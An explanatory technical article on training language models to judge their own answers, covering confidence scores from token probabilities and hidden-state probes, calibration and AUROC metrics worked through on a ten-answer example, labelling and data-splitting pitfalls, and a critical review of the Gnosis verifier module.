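# Training Language Models to Verify Their Own Answers from Internal Confidence Signals

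## Self-verification, internal signals and how confidence scores are measured

Self-verification means using a language model to judge its own answers. The result is usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. This score can be obtained by asking the model or by measuring its internal computation as it answers. Self-verification is useful because large language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A score that distinguished between them would let a system withhold doubtful answers (selective prediction), pass hard questions to a person, or pick the best of several attempts.

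The base model is the language model that produces the answers. A verifier module is a trained component that outputs a confidence score. An external verifier is a judge that gets only the question and the text of the answer, with no access to the base model's computation. Much of the research is about whether access to that computation is useful for verification.

### From a question to a score

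When a language model is given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer revises every token's vector using the tokens before it, so halfway through, the vector at the question mark carries much of the question's content. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) treats the full set of hidden states as a three-way array of layers by tokens by features. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096, so a 64-token answer produces more than eight million numbers.

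Attention mixes information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every token, each head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to one. Laid out as a grid with a row per token, they form an attention map. At the position where the answer is about to begin, one head might put most of its weight on "capital" and "Australia". Every head in every layer has its own map, and the size of each map grows with the square of the text's length. For a reasoning trace (the text a model writes in one attempt at a problem) of 12,000 tokens, a single map has 144 million cells, so any method that uses attention maps has to shrink them first.

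After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the latest token into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. For example, "Canberra" might get 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker.

Hidden states, attention maps and token probabilities are the internal signals. The cheapest confidence score comes from the token probabilities, since the model has computed them anyway. For an answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$ to a question $q$, one can add up the log-probabilities or average them:

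$$s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(t_j \mid q, t_{<j}), \qquad s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{L}\, s_{\text{sum}}$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36 as a whole and a per-token (geometric) average of about 0.71. Averaging is used because long answers get low total probabilities whatever their merit. However, Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared both scores on multiple-choice questions and found that the unaveraged one, computed as a sum of log-probabilities, was often the better guide on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. More fundamentally, both scores measure how likely the wording is, so a popular falsehood can score highly.

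A different approach is to ask. A new prompt presents the question together with "Canberra", asks whether this is correct, and stops where one word should follow. Nobody needs to let the model write that word, because the probabilities of "True" and "False" at that position are enough:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"}) + p(\text{"False"})}$$

This is the P(True) score from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Small implementation choices affect the score. Most vocabularies contain several tokens for "true", with and without a capital or a leading space, and Phalod pools the probability over all of them. The protocol in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes any case where neither "true" nor "false" is among the top predicted tokens.

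Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number and parse that number from the reply. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on chat models fine-tuned on human feedback and found that the stated confidences were usually better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities. Later comparisons disagree about which signal is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) suggests that the result can depend on how the comparison is measured, even when the answers are the same.

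A model's stated confidence probably also depends on its internal states. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) intervened on hidden states while models were answering, swapping some, adding noise to others and blocking attention between chosen positions. They found that information about confidence moves from the answer tokens to the first position after the answer, where it is stored, and then to the position where the model writes its confidence score. The information stored after the answer also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. If this is right, stated confidence is a reading of the model's hidden states, reduced to a couple of digits.

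Which suggests reading the hidden states directly. A probe is a small classifier trained on them, usually linear:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here $h$ is one hidden state, $w$ is a list of learned weights of the same length, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also tried non-linear probes, but the linear ones consistently did better. Performance depends on the layer as well. Sharma and colleagues tested every layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that detection was weakest near the input and strongest somewhat past the middle, then declined towards the output.

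These scores also differ in what they require, and *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) sorts confidence methods on that basis. A stated confidence works with any chatbot, while P(True) requires token logits. A probe requires training and access to the hidden states, which in practice means having the model's weights.

### Where correctness labels come from

Training a probe, or testing any confidence score, requires answers labelled right or wrong. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) use a typical method to produce these labels for their verifier module, Gnosis. They had the base model answer about 14,000 competition-style maths problems twice each and 40,000 trivia questions once each. A program then extracted the final answer from each output and compared it with the reference answer. They discarded outputs with no valid final answer. The method needs no human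 labelling, so it can scale to as many examples as the available compute can generate.

Programs that compare maths answers with a reference by rule almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on such programs, puts their precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) at 0.99 or better, but their average recall (the share of right answers that they accept) at only 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Right answers are often rejected over trivial differences in formatting. *TinyV* (2025) lists some that a checker can reject because of a space in "f(x) = 2 x" or a plus sign in front of an infinity symbol. Recall also depends on the problem set. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the same checker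 accepted 92% of right answers on one maths dataset and 78% on another. Sometimes the reference itself is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, are incorrect.

Free-text answers are even harder to grade because a correct answer can take many forms. Some researchers set a threshold for word overlap. Sharma and colleagues, for example, count an answer as correct if its overlap with the references averages at least 0.7 or if a learned similarity score exceeds 0.5. Others use another language model to grade the answers. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 91% used automated labels. Of those, only 23% had checked the labels against human judgement. Most of the surveyed papers therefore report results based on labels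 of unknown quality.

Length limits can also make correctness labels misleading. Every experiment caps the length of an answer, and a model that hits the cap has usually not stated its result. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one 8-billion-parameter model on 1,319 grade-school maths problems, varying only the cap. Accuracy rose from 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens to 93.18% with 1,024. At 256 tokens, accuracy was 52% and the cap cut off 59% of the outputs. Most "wrong" labels in that run would mean "unfinished", and a probe trained on them could do very well by detecting long answers. Truncation also affects some models more than others. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), answer extraction failed on 12.4% of the smallest model's responses to a general-knowledge test and on 5.4% of the largest model's, mostly because of truncation.

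*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) cut its extraction failures from 9.8% to 3.3% by raising the output limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens. Most researchers discard the outputs that still fail, which keeps false labels out of the data but makes the sample less representative. In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), successive increases in the limit reduced truncation from 80% to 50% and then 31%, which suggests that truncation depends at least as much on the problem's difficulty as on the limit. If so, discarding unfinished outputs means discarding hard problems. In Ghasemabadi and Niu's results, Qwen3 8B, one of the base models, gave no valid final answer to 36% of the maths problems. It was right on 49% of all the problems, but on about 78% of those left after the invalid answers were removed. A verifier tested only on the remaining problems therefore faces an easier set than it would meet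 in use.

### Three arrangements for training

With labels in hand, there are three places to put the training.

In the simplest arrangement the base model stays frozen and only the verifier module changes. Gnosis works this way. The module reads the base model's internal signals, outputs a probability $\hat p$, and training lowers the cross-entropy between $\hat p$ and the label $y$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

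$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,y \log \hat p + (1-y)\log(1-\hat p)\,\big]$$

A wrong answer scored 0.9 adds 2.30 to this loss, while one scored 0.6 adds 0.92, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. The base model stays unchanged, so its answers cannot get worse, but the module can use only the information already in the hidden states.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights inserted into the layers of a frozen model. The common type, LoRA, adds a compact trainable correction to the existing weight matrices. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained such adapters on ten open models, together with a linear probe as the output head, to predict the probability that the unmodified model gives to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. The prediction had to come before any answer. When untrained models were asked to state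 their expected accuracy, their numbers had a correlation of 0.04 with the truth. The trained probes reached 0.73 on topics held out of training, though the two conditions also differ in that the untrained models stated a number in words, while the trained estimate was a probe output. The network can no longer answer questions with the adapter switched on, so one has to run it once without the adapter to answer and once with it to judge.

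Joint training teaches a single set of weights to answer and to verify, with an objective for each. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) describes a family of methods that use reinforcement learning to reward a model for stating a confidence close to the actual outcome. Joint training can change the hidden states so that they carry more information about correctness. It can also improve or worsen the answers, and labels collected early in training gradually become less representative of the final model.

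### Calibration and discrimination

What makes a confidence score good? There are two separate properties, and confusing them causes a lot of trouble.

Calibration is agreement between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Of all the answers that get a score of 0.8, 80% should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

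$$\mathbb{P}(\text{correct} \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The values themselves are irrelevant to it and only their order counts.

One small example can illustrate all the measures. Suppose a model gives ten answers. Five have a confidence score of 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have a score of 0.6, and two of those are right.

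The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

In the example, the upper bin has an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, while the lower bin has an average confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.4. ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Papers define ECE differently, so comparing their scores is risky. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins and Phalod uses 10. Tian and colleagues describe the gap as squared, which would give 0.025 for the ten answers.

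ECE can be zero even when the confidence score is useless, a well-known weakness of the metric. If all ten answers get a score of 0.6, which is the overall share of right answers, ECE is zero, but the score can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues make the same point in a footnote about a system that guesses at random and always reports 50%.

The Brier score closes the loophole, because it compares each score with the outcome for that same answer:

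$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. In the example, each right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.81; at 0.6, the right answers add 0.16 each and the wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Whether that is any good depends on how hard the answers were to predict, and for this there is the Brier skill score, which compares the result with a baseline that always outputs the overall accuracy $\bar y$:

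$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}$$

The baseline here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the skill score is 1 − 0.225/0.24, or about 0.06. The ten scores are therefore barely better than a constant score, and a negative skill score would mean they were worse.

For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but the definition through pairs is easier: AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For $n_+$ right and $n_-$ wrong answers with scores $s_i$ and $s_j$,

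$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}} \Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Big)$$

Pairing each of six right answers with each of four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the same score in 10, and the lower score in 2. Counting each tie as half gives (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Chance is 0.5, and a constant score gets exactly 0.5.

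Changing every 0.9 to 0.8 and every 0.6 to 0.4 lowers ECE to zero, because each score now matches the accuracy of the answers that received it. AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order of the answers is the same.

| Scores for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | Skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 (constant) | 0 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.50 |
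| 0.8 and 0.4 (remapped) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

Real systems can also rank answers well while giving poor probabilities. Ghasemabadi and Niu tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model, a separate network trained to rate answers, on trivia answers from the open model gpt-oss-20B. It ranked answers about as well as Gnosis, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.83, but its ECE was 0.59 against 0.17 and its skill score was −1.54 against 0.19. The negative skill score means that the reward model's raw output, used as a probability, was much worse than predicting the average accuracy for every answer.

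AUROC also sometimes falls below chance. When Phalod replaced average token probability with P(True) on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, AUROC for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, the same change lowered AUROC for the small model TinyLlama from 0.562 to 0.363, which means TinyLlama tended to assign a higher probability of "True" to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

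Labelling errors change all of these metrics even when the confidence scores stay the same. If a checker rejects one of the four right answers scored at 0.9 over a formatting quirk, the AUROC of the ten-answer example drops from 0.71 to 0.60 and ECE rises to 0.25. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows formally that label errors independent of the score add noise to AUROC without favouring any method, but errors correlated with the score, for instance because both depend on answer length, distort the ranking of methods. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven confidence scores under human labels and again under automated ones, and found that the automated labels hurt the best scores most. On trivia answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score that ranked first under human labels came out around sixth, on average, under the poorer automated judges.

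### Repairing calibration afterwards

Since calibration depends on the values and discrimination only on their order, one can often fix calibration after training. The best-known method is temperature scaling. It takes the logit $z$ behind a probability, divides it by a single number $T$, and converts back:

$$\hat p' = \sigma(z/T)$$

A $T$ above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. One chooses $T$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss on held-out data. In a classifier with many classes, dividing all the logits by the same $T$ leaves the top choice unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues found this one-parameter method hard to beat. For one image classifier, it reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

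Temperature scaling fails on the ten answers because the lower group needs to move from 0.6 to 0.4, and no temperature can carry a score across 0.5. The best choice, $T$ of about 1.8, turns the scores into 0.77 and 0.56 and leaves an ECE of about 0.09. Platt scaling, an older method, adds the offset this example needs. It fits $\hat p' = \sigma(az + b)$, and here $a = 1$ with $b \approx -0.81$ gives 0.8 and 0.4 exactly. Histogram binning reaches the same values by replacing every score in a bin with the accuracy observed in that bin. An ECE of zero on the same ten answers used to fit the correction doesn't show that it works on new ones. The correction must be fitted on separate data, and it holds only so far as the new questions resemble that data.

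None of these methods can fix a score that fails to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so papers on verifiers tend to report AUROC first.

### Splitting the data by problem

The way researchers split their data can also inflate AUROC. They usually collect several answers per question, and may build a test set by shuffling all the answers and holding out a quarter. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, with ten answers per question, about 94% of questions then appear in both the training and test sets. A classifier can memorise which questions are hard, recognise them from the hidden states, and score well without any ability to judge an answer. When Sharma and colleagues trained the same detectors on data split by answer and by question, splitting by answer gave a higher AUROC in every case they tabulate, by as much as 13 points.

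Keeping each question on one side of the split may not be enough if the questions are related. The dataset in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) has several questions about each of a number of scientists, and one probe's AUROC rose from 0.730 to 0.904 when questions about the same person could fall on both sides. This kind of leakage is an easy mistake to make. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that it had inflated results in an earlier paper and in earlier versions of the same one. Leakage does not always affect results much. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), where the task was to detect errors in variants of a set of base problems, results from strict and loose splits agreed to within 0.003. But the strict split has to be run to find out. Yax and colleagues go further and keep each topic on one side of the split.

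Even with a clean split, a score can get an AUROC above 0.5 just by telling easy questions from hard ones. Suppose that in the ten-answer example all five answers at 0.9 belong to one easy question and all five at 0.6 to one hard question. The AUROC is still 0.71, but the score doesn't separate right from wrong answers to either question. Sharma and colleagues therefore also report a within-question AUROC, which compares right and wrong answers to the same question only. This score would get 0.5 on that measure. The distinction matters for claims about internal signals. When they trained a classifier on the input vectors alone, before any layer had processed them, it reached an AUROC of 82% on TruthfulQA across questions, compared with 88% for the best layer. Those input vectors depend only on which tokens the answer contains, which an outside judge can also see.

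### Three views

Researchers disagree about how to build verifiers. Some argue that a frozen model's internal signals already contain most of the information a verifier needs, so only a small module needs training. Others argue that the model should learn to answer and verify together, because training can add information about correctness to the hidden states. A third group prefers a separate judge that reads only the text, since it can be stronger than the base model and need not share its mistakes.

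## The first view: read correctness from a frozen model

The case for leaving the base model frozen rests on the claim that when the model writes a wrong answer, its hidden states and attention maps already contain evidence of the error. If so, a verifier module only has to learn how the internal signals behind wrong answers differ from those behind right ones, and doesn't need to know history or algebra. A network hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the base model may be enough for that. Because the base model's weights don't change, an operator can add the module to a system already in use, or remove it, without changing the system's answers.

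*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) argues that a model's hidden states should contain evidence of whether a statement is true, because its truth affects what text is likely to come next. "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by an explanation that people used to believe this, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is likely to be followed by text about other planets. A model that predicts both continuations well has to distinguish the two sentences somewhere in its hidden states.

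That distinction can come too late to prevent the error, because a model writes one token at a time and can't change earlier ones. Pluto was once the smallest planet, so "smallest" is a plausible word after "Pluto is the", but few true sentences begin with "Pluto is the smallest". GPT-4 completed that sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *InternalInspector I2*, tried to turn the intuition into a theorem. Suppose the internal states $\Theta$ carry at least $\Delta$ more information about the reference answer than the written answer $Y$ does. Suppose also that someone who knows $Y$, and knows whether it is right, has at most $\epsilon$ of uncertainty left about the reference answer. Then

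$$I(C;\Theta \mid X,Y) \ge \Delta - \epsilon$$

The left side is the information that the internal states add about correctness $C$ for someone who already has the question $X$ and the answer $Y$. The algebra is correct, but a frozen model can't usefully satisfy the premise. Its hidden states follow deterministically from the text it has processed, so anyone with the weights could recompute them from $X$ and $Y$. The left side is therefore zero, and $\Delta$ can't exceed $\epsilon$. The hidden states can still provide the same information in a form that a small classifier can use. The experiments test this weaker claim, which would still be valuable if true.

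### From single sentences to reasoning traces

Azaria and Mitchell built a set of 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran each sentence through a 7-billion-parameter model, recorded the hidden state at the final word, and trained a small neural network to classify it. To keep the classifier from learning the facts of a topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

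Using the best layer, the classifier averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. OPT got 54% when asked directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Sentence probability was also a poor guide. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", while the classifier scored them 0.03 and 0.62, respectively.

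Results were weaker on sentences that OPT had written itself, which is the case that matters for self-verification. On 245 of these, labelled by three people, AUROC peaked at 0.76. Accuracy reached 71% only after Azaria and Mitchell used some of the sentences to raise the cut-off for "true" to about 0.88. GPT-4, given only the text, judged 84% of the same sentences correctly. Because GPT-4 was a much stronger model than OPT, the comparison is only weak evidence about internal signals, but it does show that a good outside judge could already beat a probe on a weak model in 2023.

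InternalInspector, the system that Beigi and colleagues built, reads much more of the computation. At the last token it takes three vectors from every layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward network (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), and the hidden state. For LLaMA-2-7B this comes to about 393,000 numbers, which a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, compresses into a short vector $z$. Training combines the usual cross-entropy with a contrastive loss:

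$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\sum_j \log \frac{\exp(z_j \cdot z_j^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{z_j^-}\exp(z_j \cdot z_j^{-}/\tau)}$$

Here $z_j^{+}$ comes from another answer with the same correctness label, each $z_j^{-}$ comes from an answer with the opposite label, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds. Minimising the loss pulls right answers together and pushes them away from wrong ones.

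On trivia questions from TriviaQA, InternalInspector judged 75% of answers correctly, compared with 60% for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. Without the contrastive loss, its accuracy was 63%. The most useful signal varied with the task. Feed-forward outputs alone gave 70% accuracy on trivia, compared with 50% for attention outputs alone, but on a reading-comprehension test attention outputs were more accurate, at 73% compared with 62%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 82% to 60% when the training data came only from other kinds of task.

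However, some of the baselines were very weak. LLaMA-2 was 31% accurate when asked to judge its own trivia answers, so reversing its verdicts would have given 69% accuracy and beaten the older classifier.

Researchers have also used such probes on reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens per problem and often reach a candidate answer, re-check it and try another route. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed the hidden states at each of these intermediate answers. They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk at each paragraph containing a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the intermediate answer from each chunk and compare it with the reference answer. They merged chunks with no answer into the nearest chunk that had one.

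Each chunk supplies one training example: the last-layer hidden state $e_i$ at its final token, and a label $y_i$. The probe has two layers,

$$p_i = \sigma\big(\text{ReLU}(e_i W_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Most intermediate answers from a good model are right, so a probe could get a low loss by approving nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore weighted the cross-entropy:

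$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w\,\alpha\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big)$$

The factor $w$ is the ratio of wrong to right examples, and $\alpha$ is a setting they tuned. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, 77% of chunks on the MATH problem set were right, so $w$ is about 0.3. With $\alpha = 1$, right and wrong chunks have equal total weight. This weighting also distorts the probabilities, since a chunk with a 77% chance of being right should score 0.5. The probes were still fairly well calibrated, which suggests that tuning $\alpha$ undid much of the distortion.

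For this model the probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH and 0.82 on grade-school problems, but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. In many cases the search over settings selected a probe with no hidden layer, so a linear readout was enough. Calibration error was mostly below 0.1, but was 0.14 in one case on AIME, a mathematics competition. The most impressive figure, an AUROC above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, was measured on only 104 chunks from 25 problems.

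Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model without training in long reasoning, and the probe did much worse. This complicates the frozen-model view, because how much a probe can extract about correctness seems to depend on the base model's training.

The practical test was early exit, which goes through a trace chunk by chunk, stops at the first intermediate answer that the probe scores above a threshold, and takes that answer as final. On MATH, a threshold of 0.9 cut tokens by 19% and kept accuracy at 88.6%, the same as with full traces. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 cut tokens by 24% and reduced accuracy to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of chunks gave about 82.5% accuracy, clearly worse than the 87.4% that the probe gave at a threshold of 0.8 with a similar number of tokens. The base model had often kept generating long after its hidden states indicated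 that the answer was correct.

### How Gnosis works

Each of these probes reads a single position in the trace. Ghasemabadi and Niu designed Gnosis to read the whole trace because they assumed that signs of error are spread across it.

The module's inputs are the last-layer hidden states for every token of the question and answer, plus attention maps from one layer in five. The module first shrinks both to a fixed size, pooling the hidden states into 192 vectors and each attention map into a 256 by 256 grid. For a 12,000-token trace, each pooled vector covers about 62 tokens and each grid cell covers about 47 by 47 pairs of tokens. All later steps take the same amount of compute for short and long answers. A coarser grid of 64 by 64 lowered the AUROC of the attention half on its own from 0.92 to 0.68, while a finer grid of 512 by 512 brought no improvement.

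Two encoders then run in parallel. The hidden-state encoder starts with convolutions that combine each of the 192 positions with its neighbours at several distances. A gating step strengthens some features and weakens others. Three attention layers then combine information across all positions, and learned queries condense the useful parts into one vector, $z_{\text{hid}}$.

The attention encoder describes each map using features learned by a small image network and a set of fixed formulas. The formulas measure how spread out the attention is, how much of it lies near the diagonal (and so goes to nearby tokens), how smooth or fragmented the pattern looks, and where its centre lies. The module arranges these descriptions in a table with a row per layer and a column per head, mixes them along rows and columns, and condenses the table into a second vector, $z_{\text{attn}}$. *Gradient-Stable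 Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses a much simpler design that keeps a single entropy value per head and predicts correctness from those values.

A small gated network joins the two vectors and outputs the probability:

$$\hat p = \sigma\big(\text{GatedMLP}([z_{\text{hid}};\, z_{\text{attn}}])\big)$$

The gate can give hidden states more weight for one answer and attention more weight for another. The whole module has about 5 million parameters.

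Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over two passes through the automatically labelled maths and trivia answers described earlier. For gpt-oss-20B, the largest base model, generating the answers and training the module took about 12 hours on two A100 GPUs, or roughly $25 of rented time. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the test sets for comparison cost about $500.

Ghasemabadi and Niu also trained the hidden-state and attention halves separately on answers from Qwen3 1.7B. On maths, each half alone reached an AUROC of 0.92, and together they reached 0.95. On trivia, hidden states alone matched the complete module at 0.87, while attention alone reached 0.78. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, attention alone matched the complete module at 0.80. Attention maps therefore seem to help mainly with longer reasoning, and a system for short factual questions could omit them.

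### What Gnosis achieved

The test sets were recent maths competitions, 18,000 trivia questions held out from training, and MMLU-Pro, which was not used in training at all. The table compares Gnosis with two text judges, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was prompted to rate each answer between 0 and 1.

| Base model | Text judge | Maths: Gnosis / judge | Trivia: Gnosis / judge | MMLU-Pro: Gnosis / judge |
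|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Skywork | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| Qwen3 4B-Thinking | Skywork | 0.96 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | Skywork | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B-Instruct | Gemini | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Gemini | 0.85 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.78 |

All figures are AUROC. Gnosis scores higher in most comparisons, often by a wide margin, but it scores lower than Gemini on gpt-oss-20B's answers to maths and MMLU-Pro questions. It also scores lower on trivia answers from Qwen3 1.7B, at 0.87 against 0.90.

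Gemini was better than Gnosis at finding errors in some cases where its overall ranking was worse. PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures this. With wrong answers as the target, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged, and PR-AUC averages precision over all levels of recall. On MMLU-Pro answers from Qwen3 1.7B, Gemini scored 0.68 and Gnosis 0.56.

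Gnosis also beat a probe like Zhang and colleagues', which reads the hidden state of the final answer token. On Qwen3 1.7B, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95 against the probe's 0.86 for maths, 0.87 against 0.71 for trivia, and 0.80 against 0.69 for MMLU-Pro. Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude that correctness is a property of the whole trace, but their ablations suggest that reading more tokens helps only when the module learns which ones to weight. When they replaced the hidden-state encoder with simple pooling over all tokens and a small network, AUROC was 0.82, below the single-token probe's 0.86.

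Gnosis was trained only on complete traces, but its accuracy was close to its peak after the first 40% of a trace. On maths, it already matched the results that the Skywork model and the single-token probe achieved with the full text. A system could use this to abandon failing attempts early. But there is often no final answer to check at the 40% mark, so part of the score must reflect how hard the problem is for this model, or how the attempt is going overall, rather than detected errors. A within-question AUROC would separate these explanations from error detection, but none of the reported measures does.

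A module trained with Qwen3 1.7B could also judge larger models of the same family. It scored 0.93 on maths answers from Qwen3 4B-Thinking, against 0.96 for a module trained on that model. The loss was 0.02 to 0.03 on trivia and at most 0.01 on MMLU-Pro. Transfer was less successful between models with different styles, such as one that writes out long reasoning and one that doesn't.

The larger models' hidden-state vectors are too long for the module to accept, and Ghasemabadi and Niu describe the module in this role as a reward model. So presumably the 1.7B model reads the larger model's text, and the module reads the 1.7B model's internal signals. The module would then be an outside judge, which bears on whether a model's states hold privileged information. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests that question directly.

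### How fair was the comparison?

Gnosis, a module with only 5 million parameters, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two were prepared very differently. Gnosis was trained on tens of thousands of labelled answers from the same model it later judged, and its trivia training questions came from the same collection as the test questions. It could therefore learn which kinds of question that model tends to get wrong. Gemini had only a general prompt, and Skywork was trained to predict which answers people prefer. Gnosis therefore had two advantages, access to internal signals and practice on the generator's mistakes. Training a text-only classifier on the same labelled answers would separate their effects.

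Gnosis was not trained on MMLU-Pro, so its results there partly test whether its lead over Skywork comes from familiarity with the questions. The lead is narrower than on trivia for four of the five base models in the table, and it disappears for gpt-oss-20B. Gnosis still beats Skywork by 0.04 to 0.10 for the other models, so familiarity can't explain the whole lead.

Excluding unfinished answers affects the absolute figures more than the comparison between judges, since the same filter applied to every judge. For example, the 0.97 for Qwen3 8B on maths leaves out the many problems to which that model gave no valid answer. The competitions also contain fewer than 200 problems in total, so differences of a few hundredths are hard to interpret.

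A few of the published numbers look wrong. Skywork's results for Qwen3 4B-Thinking on trivia and on MMLU-Pro are identical on four of five measures and differ by 0.01 on the fifth, although the base model's accuracy was 54% on one and 72% on the other. Gemini's 0.92 on gpt-oss-20B's maths answers, where Gnosis trails most clearly, is also doubtful. The same row lists a calibration error of 0.10 and a Brier skill score of −1.09 for Gemini. About 55% of those answers were right, and at that rate a calibration error of 0.10 should keep the skill score above roughly −0.6. Either some of the figures are mistaken or Gemini judged a different set of answers. The broad pattern doesn't depend on these figures, but none of them deserves much weight on its own.

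Both text judges date from 2025. A text judge can improve whenever a stronger model comes out, while a module on a frozen base model can only use what that model computes. Gnosis's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore poor evidence of how it would compare with a current judge.

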